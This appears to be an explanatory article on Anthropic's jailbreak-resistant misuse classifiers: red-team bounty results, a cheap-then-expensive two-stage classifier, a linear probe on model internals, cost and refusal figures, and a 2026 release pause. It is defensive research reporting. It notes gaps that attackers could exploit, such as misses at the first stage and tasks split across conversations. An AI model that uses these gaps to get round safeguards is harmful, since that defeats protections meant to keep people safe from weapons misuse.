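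Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still happen about a quarter of the time. The time people needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four of the methods against the older design were universal and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only universal method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

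### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues split the work between two exchange classifiers. A small one checks every exchange. When it flags one, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the decision, instead of refusing immediately. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the developers can set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag about 10% of traffic.

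The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second. If the second costs 3 cents per thousand exchanges, using it alone to check 100,000 exchanges would cost $3. Using both would cost $1.30, with $1 for the first classifier to check every exchange and 30 cents for the second to check the 10,000 that reach it. Together with other efficiency improvements, the two-stage design made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. The average cost can stay low because only suspicious exchanges get the more expensive check, which weakens the first premise of the impossibility argument. However, harmful exchanges that the first classifier misses never reach the second.

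According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. A topic check is simple to define, but it works only if the filter can recognise the topic even when it is disguised.

Participants found five serious vulnerabilities, none of them universal, in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system. This was almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. How long a system goes without a successful attack therefore depends partly on who is trying to break it.

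### A probe inside the target model

The last addition is a linear probe, which works from the target model's hidden states. At each token, the probe takes the numbers from every layer, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the model's internal numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

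A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the developers train the probe on the average of the last 16 scores. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. That token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this needs only one stored number.

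Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with a polite greeting, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the greeting as harmless. The developers therefore weight each position by how suspicious the probe finds it:

weight at position t = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_T))

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t and T is the last position. With scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm and teaches the probe to avoid it. The probe did best with both averaging and weighting, and worst with neither.

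The probe let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeed, almost matching the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues tested had been trained on two small collections and failed on unfamiliar harmful prompts. Anthropic's probe was trained on a much larger and more varied set, but its purpose is also narrow, since all of these tests concern weapons.

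Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The theorem about requests doesn't apply to the probe, since it covers filters that have no access to the model's internals. If the model has already decoded a message, the result may be present in the numbers the probe reads, so the probe may not need to decode the message itself.

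### Results for the final system

In the final system, the probe monitors all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

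The table compares all four systems. Cost is relative to the older design, and the last column gives the share of real requests each system would refuse.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
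| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Of every 100,000 requests, the probe would send about 5,500 to the classifier and the system would refuse about 50. Even if all 50 were harmless, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%, compared with JailGuard's 13.8% on its own test data. When attacks are rare, that difference determines whether a filter is usable. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38% for its 2025 system, but the version of the older design in this comparison already refused only 0.073%, so the new methods account for a small part of the fall from 0.38% to about 0.05%.

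The clearest gain is in computation, which is more than 40 times lower than the exchange classifier's. The gain in security over the two middle systems is uncertain because it depends on a single vulnerability. Participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, but participants in the same kind of programme had also found none in the two-stage version, which outside experts then broke.

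An exchange classifier also has limits that more training won't remove. It can't connect pieces of a task that a user spreads over separate conversations, as some people in the Talos logs did. It may stop an answer only after the user has read the first part. When the model acts instead of writing, the system has to hold each action until the check is complete.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the essay as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address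 security*.

By Amodei's explanation, the standard a filter must meet depends on the model. A filter that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if it catches the same share of attacks, because each attack it misses could do more damage. The passage doesn't specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled poorly, whether altered requests were part of the problem, or when the pause will end. In the same essay, Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted it.

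In a joint announcement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Neither company said in the announcement how well its existing filters block such requests.
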